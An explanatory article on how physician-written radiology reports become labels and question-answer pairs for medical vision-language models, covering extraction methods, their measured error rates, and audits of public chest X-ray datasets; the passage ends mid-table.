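# Physician reports as ground truth for medical vision-language models: label quality, omissions and errors

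## What does an imaging report record, and why does it serve as the answer key?

A medical vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text, such as an answer or a whole report. Developers train these models on large collections of images with known answers, then test them on new images by counting how often the output matches the answers on file. In radiology, the specialty that interprets X-rays, CT and MRI scans, most of those answers come from reports that physicians wrote during routine care. Experts re-examined only a small share of the images to set the answers.

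The report thus serves as an answer key, although radiologists write it for the clinician treating the patient. They leave out findings that make no difference to that clinician, use information that is not in the image, and are sometimes wrong. Software then converts their text into labels, or into questions with stored answers, which introduces further errors. Most of the evidence on the size of these errors concerns chest radiographs (ordinary chest X-rays), because they make up the largest public collections of images with reports.

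### How a report comes about

An imaging study starts with a clinician's question. For example, an emergency physician who suspects fluid around a patient's lungs may order a chest radiograph. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, the request should include the relevant signs and symptoms, and a specific question helps. The radiologist should then answer that question or state what prevents an answer. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) describes the report as the final product of a consultation.

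The radiologist knows a good deal before looking at the image. The MIT-hosted documentation for MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest radiographs and reports from a Boston hospital, lists what was available to the radiologists: a short text by another clinician on the patient's condition, the reason for the examination, and earlier imaging studies. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the collection, adds that the workstation can show earlier images beside the new one and that voice recognition software transcribes the report during the reading. The text starts from a template, which the radiologist can change freely.

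Most reports have four parts. The indication gives the reason for the examination. The comparison names the earlier studies the radiologist consulted. The findings describe what the radiologist saw, and the impression is a short conclusion for the clinician. All four are brief. *ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to extract these parts from 160,000 chest X-ray reports. In the training portion, the findings averaged about 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the impression about 11.

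The MIMIC-CXR documentation includes a sample report. The indication describes a woman with a possible pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). Under findings, the radiologist wrote that the heart's size could not be judged, that a large effusion on the left and a small one on the right were both new, and that the upper lungs were clear. Opacities (whitish areas) in the right lower lobe were "better seen in prior CT". There was no pneumothorax (air outside the lung), and the spine showed mild wear. The full impression is "Large left pleural effusion".

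This report works as a reply to the clinician, but it is an odd description of a single image because it draws on information from outside that image. The radiologist called the fluid "new" after comparing the radiograph with an earlier study, which no one could have determined from the radiograph alone. The radiologist also relied partly on a CT scan to interpret the opacities. De-identification has blanked out the comparison line, so a reader of the dataset cannot tell which earlier study the radiologist used. Johnson and colleagues also removed the clinical information that the hospital's records system had inserted above each report.

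The impression omits the right effusion, the opacities and the spine, yet many labels come from the impression alone. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the same collection with ready-made labels. Those labels came from the impression wherever a report had one, as 83.2% did. Under that rule, the sample report yields only the label "pleural effusion: present", and the fact that the radiologist explicitly ruled out a pneumothorax is lost.

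### Why developers use reports anyway

Reports serve as the answer key partly because they already exist. The American College of Radiology requires a final report after every examination, and the facility must archive it. A large hospital therefore holds hundreds of thousands of images, each with a physician's report, and nobody has to pay for a second reading.

Labeling images by hand, instead of taking labels from reports, is slow and costly. Builders of photograph datasets pay crowd workers to describe pictures, but people without medical training cannot label an X-ray. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, gave this as their reason for mining labels from reports. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, call annotation by qualified readers exorbitantly expensive in many cases. Extracting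 labels from reports, meanwhile, has become easier. It used to require a custom-trained language model for each use, but a general-purpose large language model now needs only a suitable prompt, according to Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation*.

For *CheXpert*, a collection from Stanford Hospital, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) had three radiologists read 200 studies (a study is all the images from one examination) and five radiologists read another 500, for a total of 3,100 readings. Three readings for each of the 187,641 studies in the training set would have come to more than 560,000. A program labelled the training set from the reports instead.

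Five collections recur in the literature:

- ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 frontal chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health. Wang and colleagues mined labels for 14 findings from the reports, six more than in their earlier ChestX-ray8.
- CheXpert contains 224,316 chest radiographs of 65,240 patients, with labels for 14 observations. Each label is positive, negative or uncertain, or blank if the radiologist did not mention the observation.
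- MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 images from 227,835 studies, together with the text of the reports. The patients had all come through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2011 and 2016.
- ReXGradient-160K contains 160,000 chest X-ray studies with reports, from 109,487 patients at 79 sites in three US health systems.
- CT-RATE contains 25,692 chest CT scans of 21,304 patients, with reports. Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, labelled 1,000 reports by hand for 18 abnormalities and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. They also derived 2.7 million question-answer pairs from the dataset.

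### From image to score

Between the image and a published accuracy figure there are three steps, and each has its own way of going wrong.

1. A radiologist reads the image and writes the report. An omission is a finding that is visible on the image and missing from the report. The radiologist may also misread the image, or write down something that only the history or an earlier scan could reveal.
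2. A program converts the report into answers. A labeler, which can be a set of rules, a trained classifier or a large language model, produces report-derived labels: statements that a finding is present, absent or uncertain. Other programs write question-answer pairs, each a question about the image with a stored correct answer. A mismatch between the report and what the program makes of it is an extraction error. Findings that the radiologist did not mention need a decision too, and datasets often convert "unmentioned" to "absent".
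3. Developers compare the model's output with the stored answers and compute a score. Wherever the stored answer is wrong, a correct model loses a point and a mistaken one can gain it.

Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *ReXVQA* from the reports in ReXGradient-160K. GPT-4o rewrote the reports as bullet points and then turned the bullet points into about 696,000 multiple-choice questions. It worked from the reports alone, because the team wanted to avoid errors from a model that misperceives images. The best model they tested, MedGemma, picked the stored answer 83.24% of the time. This score measures agreement with GPT-4o's version of what a radiologist wrote. It measures skill at reading X-rays only to the extent that the report and GPT-4o's rewriting preserved what the image shows. Radiologists compared 200 of the questions with their images and found one mismatch, which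 suggests that the questions GPT-4o wrote mostly match the images, but this check could not detect findings that the reports left out.

Some developers skip label extraction and use the report text directly. *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard, scores model-written reports against the originals from four collections. Hamamci and colleagues trained their model CT-CLIP to match scans with whole reports. This approach avoids extraction errors, but the radiologist's omissions and mistakes remain.

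Experts have labelled a small number of images directly from the pictures, including those in CheXpert's 700 validation and test studies. These image-read labels make it possible to measure how far reports fall short.

### How the scores work

Kulkarni and colleagues give an example that is enough to define nearly all the usual measures. A model examines 100 images for one abnormality. According to the answer key, 10 images show it and 90 do not. The model flags 5 of the 10 and misses the other 5. It also wrongly flags 10 of the 90 and correctly passes the remaining 80.

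| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that match the key | 85 of 100 = 0.85 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of the positive cases that the model flags | 5 of 10 = 0.50 |
| Specificity | Share of the negative cases that the model passes | 80 of 90 = 0.89 |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of the model's flags that are right | 5 of 15 = 0.33 |
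| F1 | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value | 2 × 0.50 × 0.33 / (0.50 + 0.33) = 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible | (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32 |

The 0.78 in the last row is the agreement expected by chance. The key is 90% negative and the model's answers are 85% negative, so if the two were independent, both would be negative in 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of cases and both positive in 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, which adds up to 0.78. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

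Computing the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) requires a score for each image, not just a yes-or-no answer. Most classifiers produce such a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which it counts as "present". Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The curve plots this trade-off over all thresholds, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positive images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative images score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75.

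Accuracy is the easiest of these metrics to misread. A program that answered "absent" for all 100 images would score 0.90, higher than the model in the example, without finding anything. The problem grows as findings get rarer. In MIMIC-CXR-JPG, 1.7% of the training studies have a positive label for fracture, so if "unmentioned" counts as "absent", a program that never reports a fracture is right about 98% of the time. AUC does not have this weakness, though Kulkarni and colleagues warn that it can also look overly optimistic when positives are scarce.

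Researchers use the same measures, such as F1, to compare a model's answers with the answer key and to compare a labeler's output with a human's reading of the same reports. A labeler with an F1 near 1 reads reports well, but the score doesn't measure whether the reports match the images, because the second comparison doesn't require anyone to look at an image.

### "Reference standard" and "ground truth"

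Machine-learning papers usually call the answer key "ground truth". Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues recommend "reference standard" instead in the 2024 update of the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, a widely used reporting guideline. Research on diagnostic tests already uses that term for the benchmark against which a test is measured. They mainly object that "ground truth" implies that the absolute truth is known, whereas a label in medicine may be uncertain.

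They also trace "ground truth" to meteorology, where it meant observations made on the ground as opposed to remote sensing. Taken literally, that definition excludes most of radiology's answer keys, because a radiograph is itself a kind of remote sensing and a report is one person's interpretation of it. A biopsy, an operation or a more detailed scan would provide more direct evidence. Answer keys based on such evidence exist, but they are small. For example, a Japanese collection of chest radiographs in which later CT scans confirmed the nodules has 247 images.

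The older phrase, "ground truth", is also used for different kinds of answer key. The CheXpert paper uses it for the majority vote of three radiologists who read the images, the consensus of five who read other images, and the conclusions of two who read only the text of reports. The third is a standard for judging labelers and cannot show whether a patient had an effusion.

Even people who look at the image agree only to a limited extent. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study in which the kappa between readers of chest radiographs ranged from 0.24 to 0.63, depending on the abnormality. A single reader's opinion is therefore an unreliable standard, and a routine report is usually a single reader's opinion, written for another purpose. The term "reference standard" means only that developers chose this set of answers to score against. Tejani and colleagues want authors to report how they obtained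 those answers, including whether and how software extracted the labels from reports.

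## How are finding labels extracted from reports, and how often does extraction fail?

Rule-based programs produced the labels that come with ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR by searching reports for phrases that experts had listed. Later labelers use trained classifiers and, more recently, prompted large language models. All of these labelers make mistakes, which are easiest to trace in the rule-based programs because each step is visible.

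### How the rules work

The CheXpert labeler, which Irvin and colleagues wrote for the Stanford reports, finds mentions of 14 observations, classifies each mention, and then combines the mentions into one label per observation.

The program finds mentions by searching the impression for phrases from a long list, which radiologists compiled to cover the many ways an observation can be worded in reports. For pneumothorax, the list includes "pneumothoraces" and the abbreviation "ptx".

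Classifying a mention means deciding whether the radiologist affirmed the finding, denied it or left it uncertain. The program first parses each sentence into a graph of grammatical relations, a technique that Peng, Wang and colleagues (2017) developed for radiology reports in *NegBio*. In "Lungs are clear of acute infiltrates or pleural effusion", a grammatical link joins "clear" to "effusion", and a rule marks any finding with that link to "clear" as negated. An older tool, NegEx, counted words instead, and its early version looked only five words past "clear", so it missed findings at the end of a long list.

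The order of the rules also affects the labels. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" expresses uncertainty, but a rule that treats "exclude" as a denial would label the pneumothorax absent. The CheXpert labeler therefore checks for some uncertain phrases, including "cannot exclude", before it checks for negation, and for others afterwards. It labels a mention positive if no rule matches, so it can record a finding that the report denies in words the rules don't cover.

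The program combines all mentions of an observation into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negated. An observation with no mention stays blank. The exception is "No Finding", which the program marks positive whenever no disease is positive or uncertain.

Irvin and colleagues show the result for one real impression:

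| Text in the impression | Label |
|---|---|
| "unremarkable cardiomediastinal silhouette" (the outline of the heart and central chest) | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: negative |
| "diffuse reticular pattern" (a net-like pattern in the lungs) | Lung opacity: positive |
| the pattern "can be seen with an atypical infection" | Pneumonia: uncertain |
| "no focal consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | Consolidation: negative |
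| "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" | Pleural effusion: negative; pneumothorax: negative |
| "old right rib fractures" | Fracture: positive |

The other seven observations are blank, including cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), even though a reader would take an unremarkable outline to mean that the heart was normal in size.

### How often the rules fail

To test the labeler, two radiologists labelled 1,000 Stanford reports without seeing the images and settled disagreements by discussion. Averaged over the observations, the labeler's F1 was 0.95 for detecting that a report mentioned an observation, 0.90 for detecting negation and 0.77 for detecting uncertainty. The program used to label the NIH images did worse on the same reports. Its F1 was 0.66 for mentions of pneumonia and zero for negated cardiomegaly.

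The CheXpert rules were less accurate on reports from Boston than on those from Stanford. Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist label 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR by hand. The rules still detected mentions of common findings well, with an F1 of 0.97 for both pneumothorax and pleural effusion. For uncertain mentions, F1 fell from 0.94 at Stanford to 0.40 in Boston for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), and from 0.82 to 0.47 for pneumonia. The rules recognised none of the 14 uncertain mentions of cardiomegaly. The radiologist agreed with only 38% of the "No Finding" labels, though the sample's unusually high share of abnormal reports lowers that figure.

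Peng and colleagues sorted NegBio's errors into three types. The program missed some terms, including 30% of the nodules in one collection. It was poor at parsing the sentence fragments that radiologists often write. It also lacked rules for double negatives such as "cannot exclude", a gap that the CheXpert labeler partly closed.

Reis, de Paiva and colleagues (2022) published the most detailed check in *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*. They adapted the CheXpert rules to Portuguese for 24,959 studies from a São Paulo hospital. They translated NegEx's list of trigger words with Google Translate, and three radiologists corrected and extended the result. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen reports. In the table, a dash marks a task with no score.

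| Finding | Mention F1 | Mention recall | Mention precision | Negation F1 | Uncertainty F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Support devices | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.60 | – |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Lung opacity | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Atelectasis | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
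| Other pleural finding | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | – | 0.18 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.99 | – |
| Fracture | 0.85 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | – |
| No finding | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 | – | 0.89 |
| Lung lesion | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.89 | – | 0.80 |

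The program missed pneumonia in a third of the reports that mentioned it, and fractures in a quarter of the reports that mentioned them. Three in ten of its "No Finding" labels were wrong. The perfect scores in the top row probably come from around ten reports, since only about 1% of the images in BRAX have any pneumothorax label.

Two details make the BRAX figures less reassuring. The radiologists corrected labels "when necessary", which suggests that they started from the program's output and may have left some of its errors uncorrected. The released labels also don't match the validation results. None of the 40,967 images has an uncertain label for cardiomegaly, edema, pneumonia or pleural effusion, although the radiologists found uncertain mentions of all four in the 1,000 reports.

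### Turning "uncertain" and blank into yes or no

A model that learns to answer "present" or "absent" needs one of those answers for every image, so its developers have to decide what to do with the other two labels. Irvin and colleagues compared five ways of handling the "uncertain" label. They trained the same type of image classifier with each and scored it on CheXpert's 200 validation studies, whose labels come from reading the images. The table gives the AUC for three findings.

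| Treatment of "uncertain" | What it assumes | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the label in training | Uncertain cases resemble the rest | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Count as absent | A hedged finding is usually not there | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Count as present | The hedged finding is the likely one | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Replace with the prediction of a model trained on the clear cases | Clear cases teach a model to judge unclear ones | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
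| Keep as a third class | Uncertain images have something in common | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

No single way of handling uncertain labels was best for every finding. For atelectasis, counting uncertain labels as present worked better than counting them as absent. For cardiomegaly, treating uncertain as a third class worked better than leaving those labels out. The differences for consolidation could be due to chance.

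Irvin and colleagues' explanation is based on how radiologists write. Radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually think it is present. The common phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation" gives both findings an uncertain label, but when their panel looked at such images, it often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. Many uncertain cardiomegaly labels come from phrases like "stable cardiac contours", which fit a normal heart as well as an enlarged one. The radiologist may have had no doubt, and the label is uncertain only because the sentence doesn't say whether the heart is enlarged.

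Blank labels are far more numerous. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, counted the CheXpert labeler's output on 190,460 Stanford reports and kept explicit denials separate from silence:

| Finding | Positive | Uncertain | Explicitly negative | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 40.4% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| Atelectasis | 15.7% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 68.1% |
| Cardiomegaly | 12.2% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 80.2% |
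| Pneumothorax | 9.3% | 1.4% | 25.0% | 64.3% |
| Fracture | 3.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 94.8% |
| Pneumonia | 2.4% | 8.4% | 1.0% | 88.2% |

Irvin and colleagues' summary of the training set combines the last two columns, explicit negatives and blanks, so 95.9% of studies appear as negative for fracture. Radiologists explicitly ruled out a fracture in about 1% of those studies. Counting blanks as negative assumes that the radiologist looked for the finding and would have mentioned it, if present, in the impression, the only part of the report that this labeler searches.

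Discarding the blanks instead would make findings seem more common than they are. Radiologists seldom write that there is no atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), so among the reports that clearly affirm or deny it, 97% affirm it. A model trained only on those reports would learn that nearly every patient has atelectasis. For fracture, 79% of the reports that clearly affirm or deny it affirm it.

### Trained classifiers

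Rule-based labelers fail on wording their developers didn't foresee. Smit and colleagues built CheXbert to handle such wording. It is a classifier based on BERT, a language model that developers can adapt to new tasks with relatively few examples. They first trained it to reproduce the CheXpert labeler's output on the Stanford reports, which provided many examples but included some errors. They then trained it further on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists, plus a copy of each that software had translated into German and back to vary the wording.

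Smit and colleagues tested CheXbert and the CheXpert rules on the 687 Boston reports. For each observation, they computed F1 separately for positive, negative and uncertain labels and averaged the three, weighted by how often each occurred. CheXbert scored 0.798 on average and the CheXpert rules 0.743. The largest gain was on pneumonia, from about 0.68 to 0.84. CheXbert was still weak on lung lesions (0.66) and on the mixed category of other pleural findings (0.53).

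The errors it corrected show how the rules fail. The rules extracted a fracture from "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" and found nothing in the misspelled "cariomegaly". They marked cardiomegaly as present where the radiologist had written that the heart was slightly larger but within the normal range, and they recorded a support device from a sentence about removing a catheter.

A second radiologist who labelled the same 687 reports scored 0.805 against the first, barely above CheXbert. That is encouraging for CheXbert, but it also means that two experts reading the same short text often disagree about its labels. *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2023), a Danish study, compared six readers' labels for 200 reports with the consensus of three senior radiologists. It measured agreement with the Matthews correlation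 coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For positive findings, a radiologist with six years' experience reached 0.77, a medical student 0.71 and a radiographer with 15 years' experience 0.57. All six readers did better on negative findings.

A dataset's labels depend on which labeler extracted them. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, a study of veterans' radiographs, found that CheXpert and CheXbert had a disagreement rate of 39.1% for cardiomegaly and 10.1% for atelectasis on the MIMIC-CXR reports.

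### Large language models

*Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024) introduces MAPLEZ, a labeler built around an openly available large language model that hospitals can run on their own computers. MAPLEZ prompts the model about one finding at a time, using a short series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. It then labels the finding as present, absent, not mentioned, uncertain or "stable". The "stable" label is for reports that only compare a finding with an earlier image, which the CheXpert rules group with reports that express real doubt.

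The team hand-labelled 350 reports from MIMIC-CXR and 200 from the NIH collection. Counting "uncertain" as present and "stable" as absent, they got these F1 scores, averaged over the findings with more weight on those measured most precisely:

| Labeler | MIMIC-CXR reports | NIH reports |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (rules) | 0.860 | 0.868 |
| CheXbert (trained classifier) | 0.939 | 0.906 |
| MAPLEZ (language model) | 0.936 | 0.914 |

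On these reports, MAPLEZ clearly outperformed rule-based labeling and roughly tied with CheXbert. Two other prompting methods did worse than CheXbert, so using a language model does not guarantee better labels. MAPLEZ was weakest on edema. It missed some cases in which the radiologist had written "vascular congestion", and it sometimes wrongly labeled edema as present when the report mentioned an enlarged heart or noted that earlier edema had cleared.

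Later models score higher on narrower tasks. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.94 for GPT-4o on lines and tubes, based on 115 hand-labelled samples. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o labelled reports of clavicle, elbow and thumb radiographs with 98.1% to 99.0% accuracy, but found only some of the uncertain cases that people had identified. Uncertainty is still hard to extract, as it was for rule-based labellers.

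On 2,923 CT reports about pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries), *Who labels best?* gives F1 scores of 0.81 for rules, 0.92 for eight radiologists and 0.98 for the best language models. A hybrid that used a language model only where the rules failed reached 0.99. The reports were structured, which makes them easier to process than free text. The answer key also favours the hybrid, because software set the answers for every field the rules had handled successfully, and radiologists judged only the rest.

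For *Ran Score* (2026), radiologists studied a language model's mistakes on 21 findings and revised the prompts to fix them, using labels by six thoracic radiologists as the standard. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) describes a small model that returns the exact report text behind each label so that a person can check it. Its training labels came from CheXbert, so it may have learned some of CheXbert's errors. Developers also use language models to find mistakes in existing labels, as *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) describes for the CT-RATE collection.

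### The Edinburgh audit

Better labelers do not change the labels that thousands of researchers have already downloaded. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Rafferty and Rajan at the University of Edinburgh had two radiologists check the public labels on 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. Each radiologist looked at the image and either accepted the label or rejected it and proposed another. The table shows how many of each set of 20 labels they rejected.

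| Label | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 1 | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 2 | CheXpert, radiologist 1 | CheXpert, radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Cardiomegaly | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Pleural effusion | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Pneumonia | 11 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| Pneumothorax | 14 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Lung cancer | 17 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Total of 120, as printed | 58 | 49 | 61 | 60 |

The radiologists rejected between 41% and 51% of the labels. To find out why, Rafferty and Rajan checked the report for every image on which at least one radiologist had rejected the label. In CheXpert there were 70 such images. The report supported the radiologist in 64 cases, the public label in 5 and neither in 1. For MIMIC-CXR they give 71 images, but the corresponding counts are 61, 8 and 5, which add up to 74. They also report that the radiologists disagreed with each other on 24 images, but with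 58 and 49 rejections spread over 71 images, that number should be 35. Whichever number is wrong, the report supported the radiologist in more than 80% of the cases.

In one MIMIC-CXR report, the patient had a cough and the clinician wanted to rule out infection. The radiologist saw no new consolidation and concluded, "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the public label is pneumonia. Both Edinburgh radiologists rejected that label and chose "No Finding".

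These rejection rates and F1 scores of 0.86 and above can both be right, because most of the audit's sample consists of positive labels, and reports rule out some findings far more often than they confirm them. The training portion of MIMIC-CXR-JPG has 42,335 negative labels for pneumothorax and 9,317 positive ones. On the 687 hand-labelled reports, the CheXpert rules missed about 9% of negated pneumothoraces. At that rate they would miss some 4,000 in the training set. If most of those became positive labels, around four in ten positive labels for pneumothorax would be false, though the labeler would still look accurate on the reports as a whole.

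The audit probably overstates the problem for one class, "lung cancer", which is Rafferty and Rajan's name for a broader label that the datasets call "Lung Lesion". A radiologist could reject "cancer" on an image where the labeler had correctly extracted a nodule. Without that class, the radiologists still rejected 35 to 48 of the remaining 100 labels in each dataset. The sample is small, and there were only two readers, who had no way to record doubt. Sorting the reports also required knowing the radiologists' verdicts, so it could not be done blind.

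### A faithful label can still be false

A second report from the audit mentions a small pleural effusion, and the public label, "effusion", was extracted correctly. But one of the two radiologists saw no abnormality on the image. Comparing labels with report text cannot show whether the effusion was there.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tested MAPLEZ both ways. Besides the hand-labelled reports, they scored it on 506 other MIMIC-CXR images that radiologists had labelled by looking at them:

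| Finding | F1 against report text | F1 against image readers |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Consolidation | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Edema | 0.84 | 0.55 |

The labeler and the hospital are the same in both columns, but the scores in the second are much lower. Errors in the reports may not explain the whole drop, because image readers also disagree with one another. On 109 images that five radiologists had each read, a single radiologist's average F1 against the majority vote of three others was 0.46. MAPLEZ, working only from the reports, scored 0.56 against the same majority. The drop for cardiomegaly from 0.93 to 0.62 therefore reflects both disagreement among image readers and any omissions or errors in the reports, and these scores don't show how much each contributes.

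## How are reports turned into question-answer pairs and training text?

A vision-language model produces text, so it must be trained on text as well as labels. Developers use reports to train the model to write the whole report, to match each image with its report, or to answer questions that a program generated from the report. Some systems combine all three, including *CliQ-RRG* (Raghaw, Dar and colleagues, 2026), which turns a chest radiograph into a list of yes-or-no questions with answers.

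### Writing the report and matching it to the image

In the first method, the model receives the image and the beginning of the report and predicts the next token. The training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. Training adjusts the model to lower the total loss over all tokens. The loss does not depend on whether a word describes something visible. If the radiologist wrote nothing about an enlarged heart, any probability the model gives to a sentence about the heart raises the loss, even if the enlargement is obvious on the image.

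Matching works on whole reports. One part of the model converts the image into a list of numbers and another part does the same for the text, so that a program can compute how similar they are. In a batch of images and reports, the loss for one image is

loss = −log( e^(s/τ) / sum of e^(sⱼ/τ) over all reports j in the batch )

where s is the image's similarity to its own report, sⱼ is its similarity to report j, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count. Raghaw and colleagues got their best results with τ = 0.07. If an image has a similarity of 0.5 to its own report and 0.4 and 0.1 to two others, its own report gets a share of 0.80 and the loss is 0.22. Training then raises the first similarity and lowers the other two.

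The usual form of this loss treats every other patient's report as a mismatch, even one that would fit the image equally well. Raghaw and colleagues instead count an image and a report as matching if their disease labels are the same or nearly the same. They trained the program that predicts those labels on CheXbert's output, which has a separate value for "not mentioned". Two patients whose reports don't mention the heart therefore get matching heart labels, even if only one has an enlarged heart.

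### Questions from templates

Question-answer pairs let developers train and test a model on one finding at a time. The older way to make them is to fill in templates from labels. In *EHRXQA*, Bae, Kyung and colleagues (2023) describe building MIMIC-CXR-VQA, which has 377,391 pairs on images from MIMIC-CXR. They started from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset in which software has sorted each report's content by body region.

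1. Each image gets a table of 563 entries. An entry joins a location to a finding or device, such as "left lung" to "lung cancer", and its value is 1 for present or 0 for absent.
2. Rules make the table consistent. Pneumonia in the left middle zone also counts as pneumonia in the left lung, and lung cancer also counts as a lung opacity. The rules delete impossible combinations, such as a broken collarbone in the lung.
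3. A program picks one of 48 templates, such as "Is there [finding] in the [location]?", fills the gaps, chooses an image and looks up the answer in its table.
4. GPT-4 supplies alternative wordings, 16.5 per template on average.

The table has no value for "unmentioned". A radiologist who writes a few lines cannot address 563 combinations, so most of the zeros must be for combinations that the report didn't mention. Bae and colleagues also chose pairs so that the answers to each question were as evenly spread as possible. That stops a model from scoring well by always answering "yes", but it also means that many questions have the answer "no", which the program takes from the zeros.

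Some answers don't depend on what the radiologist wrote. For the two templates about size, the program compares the measured width of the heart, or of the upper central chest, with that of the whole chest. The answer to the heart question is "yes" if the heart takes up more than half the width. The same image can therefore have the answer "no" for an enlarged heart and "yes" for a heart wider than half the chest.

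Bae and colleagues tested on 500 images whose labels clinicians had checked by hand. The training labels are automatic. The team supports their reliability with an agreement score of 0.984 between annotators on 500 reports, which measures how consistently people read the text.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Expert Knowledge-Aware Image Difference Graph Representation Learning*, wrote their own rules to extract 700,703 question-answer pairs from MIMIC-CXR reports. The dataset is known as Medical-Diff-VQA or MIMIC-Diff-VQA. The rules find the name of an abnormality, collect nearby words for its location, type and severity, and look for wording that negates it. The team compared the results with those of other software and with the public labels, corrected the rules, and repeated this until they found few errors. The dataset includes questions such as "what level is the cardiomegaly?" and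 questions about change, which come with an earlier image of the same patient.

The answers about change come from comparing two sets of extracted findings, so they can mistake a difference in reporting for a change in the patient. In one of the team's own examples, the stored answer is that the later image has "an additional finding of fracture", because only the later report mentions one. But in that report the radiologist wrote of a "re demonstration" of the rib fractures, so an earlier film had already shown them. The answer probably describes a difference between the two reports, and the ribs may have looked the same on both images. Bae and colleagues use a similar method for pairs of studies. Their program labels a finding "resolved" if its value goes from 1 to 0, which can happen because the second radiologist saw no need to mention it again.

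### Questions written by a language model: ReXVQA

Pal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the questions for ReXVQA because they regard templates as too rigid to test the way radiologists reason. GPT-4o first turned each report into bullet points covering both normal and abnormal findings, then wrote the questions. Each question comes with four options, the correct answer and an explanation. The team revised its instructions to GPT-4o twelve times in response to radiologists' comments.

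Roughly 36% of the questions are about which finding is present and 36% about which is absent. Another 21% are about the likely diagnosis, 6% about location, and fewer than 1% about measurements and geometry.

Programs then ran seven checks on each question and removed any that failed at least one. Four checks covered the format, such as whether any field was empty. The other three tested whether a question required knowledge of radiology, called for interpretation and not just recall, and agreed with clinical guidelines. Another program removed near-duplicates, and a classifier screened for private information and bias. None of these steps compared a question with its image.

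Experts then reviewed samples. The first review, of 120 questions, found four kinds of problem. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Problem | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| More than one option was a valid answer | 10.8% | 13 |
| The question contained unnecessary comparisons, such as with an earlier image | 6.7% | 8 |
| The question needed changes to be clinically valid | 5.0% | 6 |
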